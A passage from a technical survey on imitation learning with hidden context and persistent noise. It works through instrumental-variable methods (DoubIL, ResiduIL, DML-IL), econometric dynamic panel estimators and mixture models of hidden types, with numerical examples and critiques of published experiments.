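*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* also reports experiments with two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which had to run at a speed drawn at random for each episode. The demonstrator knew the target speed. The HalfCheetah learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and the Ant learner had no information about the target until step 200, when it received the exact value.

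An experiment on two robots compared behavioral cloning with DAgger, which queries the demonstrator. One version of each method received only the current state, and another also received the last few states and actions. Cloning started from 25 demonstrations of up to 1,000 steps. On both robots, cloning earned less reward with the history than without it. DAgger did not decline sharply when given the history, and late in the episode it predicted the demonstrator's actions better with the history than without it.

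This fits self-delusion, but the bandit problem provides cleaner evidence. With 25 demonstrations, a network could also latch because of causal confusion, which can occur without hidden context. The experiments did not include a comparison learner that knew the target speed from the start. In Ant, missing context cannot explain errors that persist after step 200, because the learner knows the target speed by then. The reported uncertainty is also based on only four training runs.

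### Does the learner have to interact?

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* claims that interaction with the environment is both necessary and sufficient to prevent latching. It makes a good case for sufficiency by proving that a learner will eventually earn the same average reward as the demonstrator if it matches the demonstrator on histories generated by its own actions. The proof assumes that the history reveals enough about the context, that the learner's model can represent a suitable policy, and that the demonstrator could recover from the learner's mistakes.

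The proof offered against offline methods uses a learner walking along a cliff, with no hidden context. The learner steps off with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. Its error rate shrinks towards zero, but its chance of still being on the cliff after t steps is 1/(t + 1), so it almost certainly falls eventually. This shows that a learner can become ever more accurate on the demonstrator's states and still fail, but since the example has no hidden context, it does not show that every offline method must latch when there is one.

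In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that the apparent advantage of interaction over cloning disappears when the learner's model can represent the demonstrator's policy. Viano and colleagues study learners that cannot represent the policy but can represent its value function, the expected future reward of each action. If such a learner can query the demonstrator, the number of queries it needs depends on how complicated the value functions are. They prove that without queries or stronger assumptions, any method needs more data as the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's possible policies grows.

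In experiments by Viano and colleagues, the learners had smaller neural networks than the demonstrator. The interactive method based on value functions did better than cloning, DAgger and an offline method based on value functions, and its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's. These results show that interaction can make up for a limited model. They leave open whether interaction is needed to make up for a missing context, because the learner in these experiments sees every state that the demonstrator sees.

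Ortega and colleagues ask what goes wrong when a learner has only recordings of a demonstrator. Suppose the learner tries an action that differs from the recorded one. The rest of that recording no longer shows what would have happened, and another recording that begins with the learner's action may come from a different hidden context. Collecting more recordings does not help, because the context influenced the actions in all of them. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about the hidden context, and in 2021 they described learning an adaptive policy from demonstrations alone as an open problem.

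The claim that interaction is necessary is too strong for the paper's own five-armed bandit example, where fairly simple assumptions let a learner get the right rule from logs alone. Suppose the analyst knows that one arm is correct throughout each episode and has logs of 2,000 pulls each by demonstrators who err 10% of the time. In each log, the correct arm accounts for about 1,800 pulls and each wrong arm for about 50. The analyst can infer the context from the most frequently pulled arm, then count how often correct and wrong arms gave positive feedback. The intervention formula requires only these frequencies, so a learner could start with the right rule without having pulled an arm during training.

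This solution works because the demonstrators made mistakes. If they had always pulled the correct arm, the logs would contain no feedback from a wrong one. The analyst would have to assume what such feedback looks like, or let the learner pull some wrong arms to find out.

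## Persistent noise and instrumental variables

A learner that lacks the demonstrator's private information should try to infer it, but should not reproduce persistent noise, such as the wind in the quadcopter log. Instrumental variables, a method from econometrics, can sometimes separate this noise from the demonstrator's rule.

Swamy and colleagues model the noise as a series of independent disturbances u_t with mean zero, each of which affects two actions in a row:

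a_t = π_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t−1}

Here π_E(s) is the action the demonstrator intends in state s. The disturbance u_{t−1} alters the action a_{t−1}, which in turn alters the state s_t. u_{t−1} also alters a_t directly. Besides wind, their examples include sticky brakes, raw-material costs that affect a product's price, and control systems that adjust the user's actions.

### A linear case

Suppose the next state is simply the last action, and the demonstrator always aims for half the current state:

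s_{t+1} = a_t, and a_t = 0.5 s_t + u_t + u_{t−1}

If each disturbance has variance 1, the state has variance 4 and the covariance between neighbouring states is 3. Behavioral cloning regresses a_t on s_t and gets a coefficient of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.25 is the covariance between the state and u_{t−1}, which is 1, divided by the variance of the state.

The previous state s_{t−1} can serve as an instrument because it was fixed before u_{t−1} and u_t occurred, and it is correlated with a_t only because it helped to produce s_t. The covariance between s_{t−1} and a_t is 1.5, and the covariance between s_{t−1} and s_t is 3. Dividing the first by the second gives the simplest instrumental variable estimate, 0.5, which matches the coefficient in the demonstrator's rule.

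The previous state helps only as an instrument. If the learner uses it as a second input, the fitted rule is 1.07 s_t − 0.43 s_{t−1}, which is further from the true rule than the one fitted to s_t alone. Once s_{t−1} is known, most of the remaining variation in s_t is noise, so the regression relies on the noise even more. The table compares the three rules on the recordings and when each acts in fresh noise of the same kind.

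| Rule | Mean squared error on the recordings | Variance of the state when the rule acts |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator's | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| Cloned from the current state | 1.75 | 8.0 |
| Cloned from the current and previous states | 1.43 | 9.8 |

The better a rule predicts the recorded actions, the more widely the state swings when the rule is in control.

Economists call this the problem of a lagged outcome with correlated errors. In the version discussed with Heckman's work, the hidden influence fades by a constant proportion each period, and it can't be separated from habit in any record. Here the separation is possible because the noise stops completely after two actions. If the noise instead faded by half at every step, with a fresh shock each time, cloning would give 0.80 and the instrument 0.69, so the instrument would reduce the error but not remove it.

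### What makes the previous state valid

An instrument must be independent of the noise, be related to the current state, and affect the action only through the current state. The last condition fails if the demonstrator acts on remembered information that is missing from the recorded state. For example, suppose a pilot judges the craft's speed from its last two positions, but the recorded state contains only the current one. The earlier position then affects the pilot's action directly, so it is not a valid instrument.

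The noise must also be additive. With that assumption, Swamy and colleagues can recover the demonstrator's rule in cases where Zhang and colleagues' test, which uses only the causal graph, offers no guarantee. Without it, an instrument generally only narrows the rule to a range of possibilities. Additive noise is plausible for wind and for costs measured in money. It is harder to defend for another of Swamy and colleagues' examples, in which a second illness changes whether an intensive care patient receives treatment. A yes-or-no treatment cannot be an intended value plus noise independent of that value.

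Comparing the two estimates tests for confounding. Swamy and colleagues prove that the cloned policy minus the instrumental one equals the average noise in each state, E[u_{t−1} | s_t]. In the linear case this is 0.25 s_t, so when the state is 2, the expected noise is 0.5. Econometricians have long compared least squares with instrumental estimates for the same purpose. A large gap is good evidence of confounding only if the instrument is valid and there are enough data, because a bad instrument also produces a gap.

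### DoubIL and ResiduIL

For policies that are not straight lines, Swamy and colleagues replace the ratio of covariances with a condition that must hold for every earlier state s:

E[a' − π(s') | s] = 0

where s' and a' are the next state and the next action. Individual errors a' − π(s') can be large, but their average must be zero whatever the earlier state was. The cloned rule in the linear case violates this. Given s, the next action averages 0.375 s, but the rule's prediction averages 0.75 × 0.75 s, or about 0.56 s.

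The first of their two algorithms, DoubIL, needs a simulator and imitates twice:

1. Clone the recorded actions, noise included.
2. From each recorded state, draw an action from the clone and simulate the next state. The noise in this simulated state is typical of the log, but it is not the particular noise that went on to affect the recorded next action.
3. Fit a second policy so that its average over the simulated next states matches the recorded next action.

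In the linear case, the simulated next state averages 0.75 s and the recorded next action averages 0.375 s, so the second policy has a slope of 0.5. The third step must average over simulated states to get this slope. The printed algorithm instead pairs each recorded action with a single simulated state and runs an ordinary regression, which would give a slope of 0.28 here. The implementation described in Swamy and colleagues' appendix averages over four simulated states in one task and eight in another.

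ResiduIL needs no simulator. It sets the policy against an adversary f that sees only the earlier state and tries to predict the policy's next error. The policy minimises, and the adversary maximises,

E[2(a' − π(s')) f(s) − f(s)²]

The adversary's best choice is f(s) = E[a' − π(s') | s], which makes the payoff the average of f(s)². Against the cloned rule in the linear case, the adversary would learn to predict an error of −0.19 s. The policy reduces its loss by making its errors less predictable from s, and they are completely unpredictable from s when its slope is 0.5. In practice, the adversary and the policy are both neural networks that take small gradient steps in turn.

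Swamy and colleagues tested the algorithms on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. They trained a demonstrator for each task and added Gaussian noise to its actions, reusing each draw at the next step. On the lander, both algorithms matched the demonstrator's intended actions more closely than cloning did, especially with little data. On the robots, the algorithms also earned more reward than cloning and came close to the demonstrator when given enough data. These experiments show that the algorithms can work with neural networks, but the researchers generated the kind of noise the algorithms assume and averaged over only four training runs.

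### Weak instruments

An instrument that barely predicts the current state is of little use even if it is valid. Statisticians call the resulting difficulty ill-posedness. Swamy and colleagues measure it with κ, the largest possible ratio between a policy's true error and the part of that error that the instrument can detect:

κ = max over π of √E[(π_E(s') − π(s'))²] / √E[(E[a' − π(s') | s])²]

In the linear case, κ is 1 divided by the correlation between the state and the instrument, or 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33. When noise lasts longer, the learner has to use an older state. If each disturbance affects eleven actions in a row instead of two, the most recent valid instrument is the state ten steps back. Its correlation with the current state is 0.14, so κ is 7.3. Longer noise also makes cloning worse, with a slope of 0.97, so the instrument gets weaker as cloning gets worse.

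This ratio enters the guarantee on performance. If the detectable error is at most ε, the learner's total reward over T steps falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

c κ ε T²

where c measures how easily a small change in the intended action shows through the noise, and is 1/2 for standard normal noise. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the task has 100 steps. With κ at 1.33, the bound is 67. With κ at 7.3 it is 363, which is no guarantee at all, because rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the loss can never exceed 200.

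### A cause that never changes

The wind in this report's first quadcopter example blows the same way for a whole flight. No earlier position on that flight is independent of the wind, so neither DoubIL nor ResiduIL would recover the pilot's rule. Such constant noise has to be handled like a permanent difference between people.

To see what goes wrong, replace the noise in the linear case with a permanent type c:

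a_t = 0.5 a_{t−1} + c + u_t

where c differs between people and both c and u_t have variance 1. Once everyone has settled into their long-run pattern, a regression of a_t on a_{t−1} gives 0.875. Using a_{t−2} as an instrument gives 0.93, which is worse. The type affects every past action equally, while the effect of any one shock fades, so older actions reflect the type more and more purely. With a_{t−3} as the instrument the estimate is 0.96, and it approaches 1 as the analyst goes further back.

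Subtracting last period's equation from this period's removes the type:

a_t − a_{t−1} = 0.5 (a_{t−1} − a_{t−2}) + u_t − u_{t−1}

An ordinary regression on these changes doesn't work either. The shock u_{t−1} raises a_{t−1} on the right but appears with a minus sign in the error, so the estimate is −0.25. Giving each person a separate intercept produces the same estimate when the record contains only three actions, which is the bias in short records mentioned earlier. But a_{t−2} came before both u_{t−1} and u_t, and subtraction has removed the type from the equation, so a_{t−2} is a valid instrument. Its covariance is −1/3 with the change on the left and −2/3 with the change on the right, and the ratio of the two is 0.5.

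T. W. Anderson and Cheng Hsiao proposed this estimator in 1981. Manuel Arellano and Stephen Bond extended it in 1991 by noting that every action before a_{t−1} is also a valid instrument. With six recorded actions per person, the third action's equation has one instrument, the fourth's has two, and so on, which gives ten conditions in all. There is only one coefficient to estimate, so the analyst can give the more informative conditions more weight and check whether all ten agree.

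A person can have both a permanent type and persistent noise. If the error is c + u_t + u_{t−1}, subtracting the previous period's error leaves u_t − u_{t−2}, and a_{t−2} is no longer a valid instrument because it contains u_{t−2}. Using it gives an estimate of 1.5. The analyst has to go back one more step, to a_{t−3}, which again gives 0.5. Arellano and Bond's method includes a test for this kind of leftover correlation.

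Instruments for changes are weak when behaviour is very persistent. In the example, the correlation between a_{t−2} and the change it instruments is −0.25. If the true coefficient were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the correlation would be only −0.05.

In the quadcopter example, subtraction alone is enough because the constant wind is the only disturbance. On the flight with rightward wind, the craft's first step took it from 0 to 1 metre off the line, and its second step was half a metre. The step changed by −0.5 metres when the position changed by 1 metre, which is the pilot's rule.

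### Why subtraction fails for yes-or-no choices

Subtraction removes the type only if the type adds the same amount to the outcome every time. In a model of yes-or-no choices, the type instead adds to an index, and the person chooses 1 if the index plus a shock is above zero. Suppose that, in a logit model, having chosen 1 last period raises the index by 1. For someone whose index would otherwise be 0, this raises the chance of choosing 1 from 50% to 73%. For someone whose index would otherwise be 3, it raises the chance from 95% to 98%. The effect of the past choice on this probability depends on the type, so subtraction does not remove the type.

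Anderson and Hsiao's estimator would give a misleading average effect for such choices. Suppose the index after a 0 is −0.5 for half of the population and 3 for the other half, and a past choice of 1 adds 1 to the index in both groups. That past choice then raises the probability of choosing 1 by 24 percentage points in the first group and by 3 in the second, or by 14 on average. The estimator gives 23, because it depends mostly on people who change their choice, and nearly all of them are in the first group. It does give zero when fixed types are the only reason for persistence. In the logit model, an analyst can also remove the type by conditioning instead of subtracting.

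Dynamic choice models are more complicated because people take the future into account, so a person's type and persistent shocks both affect the value of each action through all later periods.

### Entry and exit with persistent costs

*An Instrumental Variable Approach to Dynamic Models* (Berry and Compiani, 2019 draft, published 2023) drops Rust's assumption that unobserved shocks are independent over time. Its simplest example is a firm that decides each year whether to operate in a market. The firm pays a one-off sunk cost to enter, and its running costs vary in ways the analyst doesn't see. If low costs persist, firms already in the market will tend to have low costs, so the recorded state is correlated with the hidden one.

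The instruments are past conditions that affected earlier decisions but do not directly affect current ones, such as the market's population years ago. Because the policy is not linear in the hidden cost, these instruments usually give a range of answers instead of one.

An example with invented numbers shows how the range arises. A firm's cost has a rank among its possible costs, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A firm outside the market enters if its cost rank is below τ₀, and a firm inside stays if its cost rank is below τ₁, which is higher than τ₀ because staying requires no entry cost. The table gives the share of markets with each outcome.

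| | Large market ten years ago | Small market ten years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays in | 72% | 19% |
| Firm enters | 3% | 18% |
| Firm leaves | 8% | 1% |
| Firm stays out | 17% | 62% |

If past size is a valid instrument, cost ranks have the same distribution in both columns. Every entrant has a rank below τ₀, so the right-hand column implies that τ₀ is at least 0.18. Every firm with a rank below τ₀ operates, whether or not it was in the market before, and only 37% of firms in that column operate, so τ₀ is at most 0.37. The same reasoning applied to the left-hand column shows that τ₁ is between 0.75 and 0.92. Pooling the two columns equally gives wider bounds, 0.11 to 0.56 for τ₀ and 0.56 to 0.96 for τ₁.

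The numbers come from true cutoffs of 0.30 and 0.80. An analyst who assumed independent costs would take the cutoffs to be the pooled shares of outsiders who enter and insiders who stay, which are 0.21 and 0.91. This overstates the gap between the cutoffs and so makes a firm's history look more important than it is. One period of data cannot rule out these wrong values, because they lie within the ranges. Several periods are more informative because they also limit how persistent costs can be. For instance, if costs never changed, no firm could enter one year and leave the next.

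Berry and Compiani then require that the cutoffs be optimal for a forward-looking firm. In a simulation of 50,000 markets, they compared their method with the standard two-step method of Hotz and Miller, which estimates choice probabilities from the data and assumes independent shocks. They used both to predict what would happen if regulation raised running costs and slightly lowered the cost of entry. With a strong instrument, their method put the change in the number of firms per market after five years between −0.17 and −0.11. The true change was −0.12, and the standard method predicted −0.32. Under the assumption of independent shocks, costs change far more often than they do in the simulated markets, so the standard method predicts too much entry and exit.

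They also applied the method to ready-mix concrete plants in 428 isolated American markets from 1994 to 2005, with growth in household income between 1969 and 1989 as the instrument. The estimated sunk cost was between 2.55 and 2.73, in units where the yearly shock to profits ranges from −1 to 1. Assuming independent shocks gave about 1.45. Ignoring persistence affects the estimate in two opposite ways. It usually exaggerates the importance of the past, which raises the estimated sunk cost. But it also lowers the estimate, because a firm that expects a bad year to be followed by others has more reason to leave, and it takes a larger sunk cost to explain why it stays. The second effect appears to be larger in these data.

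The result depends on old income growth being unrelated to present shocks. A town that grew quickly in the 1970s may still have cheap land or be building many roads. The instrument would then have the same fault as a past action in the example with permanent types.

### Removing the future from the equation

Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues (2018) found a way to use ordinary linear instruments in some dynamic choice models. They compare two courses of action that end in the same place, so that everything afterwards cancels out. For example, a firm that enters this year and leaves next year ends up outside the market, as does a firm that stays out in both years.

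Suppose many firms in a market face the same hidden profit shock ξ_t, which may persist, as well as independent private shocks of the kind in Rust's model. Let p_t(1 | x) be the share of firms in state x that operate, where x is 1 for firms already in the market, and suppose that leaving is free. Then

ln[p_t(1 | x)/p_t(0 | x)] + β ln[p_{t+1}(0 | 1)/p_{t+1}(0 | 0)] = r(x) + ξ_t + forecast error

where r(x) is the rest of this year's profit from operating. The analyst can calculate the left side from the data once β is known. The right side is this year's profit plus an additive error, so an instrument can separate the effect of, say, the product's price from the hidden shock. The equation holds however long ξ_t persists.

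Berry and Compiani point out, however, that the method recovers payoffs but not how the hidden shocks evolve over time. An analyst needs both to predict how many firms will remain ten years after a new regulation.

### The past choice as an instrument

Sometimes a person's own previous choice can serve as the instrument. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (Bruneel-Zupanc, 2025) studies people who decide at the same time whether to work and how much to spend. Workers may spend more because they work, or because people with expensive tastes are more likely to take jobs. To separate these explanations, Bruneel-Zupanc uses whether the person worked last period as an instrument. Past work affects whether they work now if changing status is costly, but it should have no further effect on their spending once their present work, wealth and type are taken into account.

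Retirement is the clearest case, if nobody returns to work. People who had already retired last period are retired this period whatever their current taste for spending, so their median spending is what a retired person with median taste spends, say $20,000 a year. Suppose 30% of the people who were working last period retire this period, and 60% of these new retirees spend less than $20,000. Those low spenders have below-median taste and make up 18% of the group. Half of the group must have below-median taste, so the other 32% are still working. They are 46% of those who still work, so a worker with median taste spends the amount at the 46th percentile of workers' spending. Repeating this for every level of taste gives the spending rules for both retirees and workers.

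The calculation assumes that people rank in the same order by taste whether they work or not, and that the taste shock is new each period. If the shock persisted, last period's taste would have influenced last period's work, which is the instrument, so the instrument would be correlated with the present shock. Bruneel-Zupanc therefore rules out correlated shocks when the past choice is the instrument, and allows persistence only through permanent types. The method first estimates those types from each person's sequence of choices, which requires more than six observations per person, and then uses the instrument within each type.

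This assumption is reasonable for lasting differences in temperament, but it would fail if tastes drifted over a few years or if spending habits formed at work continued after the person left.

### Noise and private information together

The airline's pricing staff know about the season but not about fluctuations in operating costs, and the log contains neither. For this situation Shao and colleagues propose a method called DML-IL, where DML stands for double machine learning. Their model of the recorded action is

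a_t = π_E(s_t, o_t) + n_t

Here o_t is the demonstrator's private information, which can change over time and can affect the action, the reward, and the next state. The noise n_t can affect states and actions, but not the reward directly.

They assume that the noise at time t is independent of the noise k steps earlier. The history up to that point, h_{t−k}, can then serve as the instrument, and the policy π(h_t) has to satisfy

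E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

The learner first fits a model that simulates the last k steps from the older history. It then fits a policy to the simulated histories to match average actions given h_{t−k}, as in DoubIL. For the best statistical guarantees, the learner fits the two models on separate parts of the data and rotates the parts. The bound on lost reward is T²(cκε + 2δ), where δ measures how much of the private information the history leaves unknown.

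The condition does not determine the policy as fully as the paper suggests, because the older history is both the instrument and one of the policy's inputs. In the first linear case, suppose the learner may use b₁ s_t + b₂ s_{t−1}, with s_{t−1} as the instrument. The condition requires only that 0.75 b₁ + b₂ = 0.375. The demonstrator's rule, with b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = 0, satisfies it, but so does a rule with b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 0.375, which doesn't use the current state at all. Adding more of the past doesn't help, because a forecast of the action from old history alone always satisfies the condition. If the learner's model can represent that forecast, κ is infinite and the bound is vacuous. The policy's use of old history must therefore be limited, and Swamy and colleagues do this by making the current state its only input.

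DML-IL nevertheless had the lowest error and the highest reward in Shao and colleagues' experiments. These used a ticket-pricing simulation and three simulated robots that had to follow a changing target speed, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. ResiduIL came second, since it removed the noise but couldn't infer the season or the target speed. Cloning earned little more than a random policy in the pricing task, with or without the history as an input. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and with noise lasting 20 steps its reward in the pricing task was close to ResiduIL's.

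The method used to solve the condition also mattered. On the Ant robot, two other published methods had errors only slightly lower than cloning's.

The user has to supply k, and the data generally can't confirm it. A value that is too large is safe but weakens the instrument. To test values that are too small, Shao and colleagues generated noise lasting 10 steps and ran DML-IL with k below 10. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator without noise scores 1.

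| Assumed length of noise | Correlation between the noise now and that many steps ago | Reward, HalfCheetah | Reward, ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

In HalfCheetah, a moderate error in the length did little harm, but the reward halved when the length dropped from 6 to 5. In ticket pricing, the reward fell steadily as the error grew. A user who is unsure of the length would do better to choose one that is somewhat too long.

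The robot experiments favour the method in one respect, because the researchers rescaled the recorded position by the target speed so that the history would reveal the target. Instruments do not prevent the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, and a deployed policy that uses the history is vulnerable to it. A history that clearly reveals the target would correct such a mistake, as the reliable feedback does in the five-armed bandit.

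## Modelling the hidden type or conditioning it away

A fixed type shifts the odds of a yes-or-no choice by an amount that subtraction can't remove, so econometricians handle such types in two other ways. They can model the types, estimating how common each one is and how it behaves, or condition them away by using only comparisons between records in which the type cancels. Modelling gives a policy for each type but requires assumptions about how the types are distributed. Conditioning avoids those assumptions but recovers much less.

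### A likelihood with types in it

Suppose there are K types and a share π_k of people belong to type k. If the analyst knew someone's type, the probability of their record would be a product of one-period choice probabilities, as in Rust's model. Since the type is hidden, the analyst averages that product over types:

P(a_1, …, a_T | x_1, …, x_T) = Σ_k π_k Π_t P(a_t | x_t, k)

Here x_t is the recorded state. If the type also affects how the state changes, the product needs a factor for each transition. This model is called a finite mixture. In the population where half of the people choose 1 with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, the probability of three 1s in a row is ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 0.365.

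This likelihood is hard to maximise directly because the sum is inside the logarithm. The usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing people's types and re-estimating how each type behaves. Suppose an analyst with three choices per person starts by guessing that the two types are equally common and choose 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who chose 1 three times is then of the first type with probability 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77%, and someone who chose 1 twice with probability 60%. The analyst divides each person between the types in these proportions and recalculates how often the first type chooses 1, which gives 0.71. Further rounds give 0.84, 0.89 and 0.90, which is the true value.

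A starting guess of 0.5 for both types would never change, because every record would count equally towards both. Arcidiacono and Miller (2007) therefore suggest, in *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, perturbing the estimates from a model without types and starting from those.

### Avoiding the dynamic programme

When people look ahead, estimating their payoffs requires solving for the value of every state at each trial set of payoffs, and hidden types multiply that work. In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a shortcut that uses the information about future values contained in choice probabilities. With shocks of unit scale, the softmax rule implies that V(s) = Q(s, b) − ln π(b | s) for any action b.

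The shortcut works especially well for Zurcher's buses. Replacing an engine resets the mileage, so the value of replacing next month does not depend on the mileage by then, provided the cost of replacement doesn't either. This value cancels when we compare keeping the engine now with replacing it now. If k is the bus's hidden type, such as how hard its route is on engines, what remains is

Q(keep) − Q(replace) = r(keep) − r(replace) + β { E[ln π(replace | s', k) | replace] − E[ln π(replace | s', k) | keep] }

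Suppose the chance of replacement next month is 1% if Zurcher keeps the engine now and 0.1% if he replaces it. The difference in braces is then ln 0.001 − ln 0.01, or −2.30, which the analyst can compute without solving the dynamic programming problem. Keeping the engine therefore lowers future value by 2.30β relative to replacing it.

The difficulty is that π(replace | s, k) is the choice probability for one type, and the log doesn't record types. Arcidiacono and Miller's solution is to estimate these probabilities inside the EM loop. Each round has four steps:

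1. For every bus, compute the probability q that it belongs to each type, given its whole record and the current estimates.
2. Average q over buses to update the shares of the types.
3. Hold the choice probabilities fixed and choose the payoffs that maximise the log likelihood, weighting each observation by q.
4. Update the choice probabilities for each type, either from the model with its new payoffs or by counting how often buses in each state had their engines replaced, weighted by q.

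The types may also change over time according to a Markov chain. The likelihood then sums over every possible path of types, and two types over 20 periods give more than a million paths. A recursion from the literature on regime switching computes this sum quickly by carrying forward only the current probability of each type. Arcidiacono and Miller tested the method on simulated data about teenagers' schooling and drug use, and about firms entering markets where unobserved demand changes over time. In the schooling example, the estimates were almost as precise as those from solving the full model. The published version, *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011), also reports good precision and computing times.

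Many problems lack the reset that makes the bus problem easy. For these, Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning tool. It estimates long-run values from pairs of consecutive observations, so the analyst doesn't need a model of the transitions. Adusumilli and Eckardt combine it with EM to allow for permanent types.

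Mixture models suit large populations with short records because they estimate the share of each type without assigning individuals to types. Buchinsky, Hahn and Hotz instead use cluster analysis to assign each decision maker to a type, which Arcidiacono and Miller consider better suited to a small number of long-lived agents. Many imitation datasets fit that description, with a few demonstrators and thousands of steps from each.

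### How much data the types require

EM will return some set of types from almost any data, whether or not the data determine them. Two choices per person are not enough to determine two types. A population in which half the people choose 1 with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1 produces exactly the same distribution of two-period records as one in which 40% choose 1 with probability about 0.99 and 60% with probability about 0.17. A third choice distinguishes them, because the probability of three 1s in a row is 0.365 in the first population and 0.391 in the second. In general, when people of a given type choose independently with constant probability, identifying K types requires 2K − 1 yes-or-no choices per person.

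Recorded covariates reduce this requirement. Hiroyuki Kasahara and Katsumi Shimotsu showed in 2009 that three periods are enough, even with many types, under three conditions:

- The covariates take at least as many values as there are types.
- They evolve in the same way for every type.
- The types respond to them in sufficiently different ways.

Given the type and the covariates, the three choices are then independent, like three separate measurements of the type. If habit makes each choice depend on earlier ones, this independence fails. The analyst can restore it by holding the choice and state fixed in alternate periods, but this requires a longer record. Kasahara and Shimotsu's result for a stationary model with state dependence requires six periods.

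The condition about different responses is the hardest to check. Suppose one type of shopper buys a product with probability 0.9 at a low price and 0.7 at a high price, a second type with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and a third with probability 0.1 at both prices. At either price, the second type buys as often as an even mixture of the other two, so these types fail the condition. This would be obvious to someone who could see the types, but Bunting (2023) points out in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* that Kasahara and Shimotsu acknowledge the condition cannot be tested with the observed data. In general, the data also give only a lower bound on the number of types.

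Bunting replaces the untestable condition with assumptions that are easier to judge. The shocks follow the usual logit distribution, payoffs are linear in the covariates, at least as many covariates vary continuously as there are actions, and each action's payoff responds to the covariates in its own way. A short panel then determines the distribution of types, even if they vary continuously along several dimensions, such as a worker's ability in each of several occupations. If the number of types is finite, the data also determine that number. However, the type may affect only payoffs, not how the state evolves, which rules out a patient whose hidden weakness slows recovery.

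Yingyao Hu and Matthew Shum showed in 2012 that when the hidden variable changes over time, four periods of data determine the whole process if it is stationary, and five if it isn't. The hidden variable must follow a Markov process and, in Bunting's reading, must be a single number that affects how the recorded state changes. It is not enough for the hidden variable to affect choices, as an elderly parent's need for care does in the earlier example.

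### The first recorded state

A mixture model must also account for how each record begins. If past choices affect present ones, the first recorded choice depends on both the type and an earlier, unrecorded choice. Many analysts take the first recorded choice as given and assume it is independent of the type, which creates the initial conditions problem.

The mistake can make a fitted model miss the types altogether. Suppose each record from the population without habits contains a first choice and two later ones. Of the people who start with 1, nine in ten are of the type that usually chooses 1, and 73% choose 1 twice more. An analyst fits a model with a habit and two equally common types, one leaning towards 1 as strongly as the other leans towards 0. The analyst assumes that both types are equally likely whatever the first choice was. In this model, only a habit can make people who start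 with 1 more likely than others to choose 1 next, and the best fit makes the two types identical and has everyone repeat their last choice with probability 0.82. It predicts that 67% of the people who start with 1 will choose 1 twice more, rather than 73%. This is a poor fit, but no other parameter values fit better.

Heckman's solution, also from 1981, adds an equation that predicts the first recorded choice from the type and whatever the analyst knows about the person at that time. The analyst estimates this equation together with the rest of the model. In this example, the first choice would be 1 with probability 0.9 for one type and 0.1 for the other under the added equation.

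Jeffrey Wooldridge proposed the reverse in 2005, taking the first choice as given and letting the distribution of types depend on it. The analyst would find that 90% of people who start with 1 are of the first type, and a model with no habit then fits the data exactly. Wooldridge's method is easier to run, because when types are normally distributed, the analyst can use standard software and add the first choice and the person's covariates as extra inputs. Both methods need the added equation to have roughly the right form, and analysts can't check this from short records.

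Another option is to assume that the process had reached its long-run distribution before recording began. The model then implies how often each type should be in each state at the start. Simonov and colleagues use this assumption for supermarket purchases, where a household's state is the brand it last bought. Their algorithm repeatedly draws the unrecorded first state along with the household's tastes. The assumption is reasonable for margarine, which people have bought for decades, but would fail for a new product.

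Simonov and colleagues compare this method with two common shortcuts. One treats the first recorded brand as unrelated to taste, which tends to overstate loyalty. The other assumes that households start with no loyalty to any brand, so the model attributes some early repeat purchases to taste and understates loyalty. Both biases persisted in simulated panels longer than the usual shopping databases. In two margarine datasets, covering two and a half years and six years, the corrected estimate lay between those from the two shortcuts, which were off by a factor of 2 to 2.5. They conclude that Dubé and colleagues had understated brand loyalty by more than half. This widens the gap between the studies that find inertia in grocery purchases and the ketchup and bottled-water studies that find little.

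Simonov and colleagues also suggest running both shortcuts as a quick test. In their simulations, the true value lay between the two estimates, and both estimates were zero when there was no state dependence. The test is unreliable for very short records, since in the example above one shortcut gave a large estimate of habit where there was none.

### Demonstrations that start midway

Imitation datasets can have the same fault. Driving datasets often consist of short scenes cut from longer drives, as do the Waymo scenes that Zhou and colleagues used. By the time a scene starts, a driver who likes to go fast is probably already going fast. A model with a hidden driving style usually draws the style from the same distribution for every scene, which makes it independent of the first frame. The calculation for the two types then applies, with "drove fast" in place of "chose 1". The model will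 underestimate how much drivers differ and learn that a car should keep whatever speed it starts with.

The fault does not arise in simulated benchmarks that reset each episode to a random state before the demonstrator has acted. It also does not affect plain behavioral cloning, which does not model a hidden style, although a cloned policy can still learn to keep its speed for the other reasons already described.

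Wooldridge's correction is easy to apply here, because a neural network can take the first frame as an input when it predicts the distribution of styles. The learner should use that prediction if it takes over from a human driver mid-journey, since the current speed is evidence of that driver's style. If an engineer set the speed for a test, the learner should start from the overall share of each style instead.

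### Multiple intentions and latent codes

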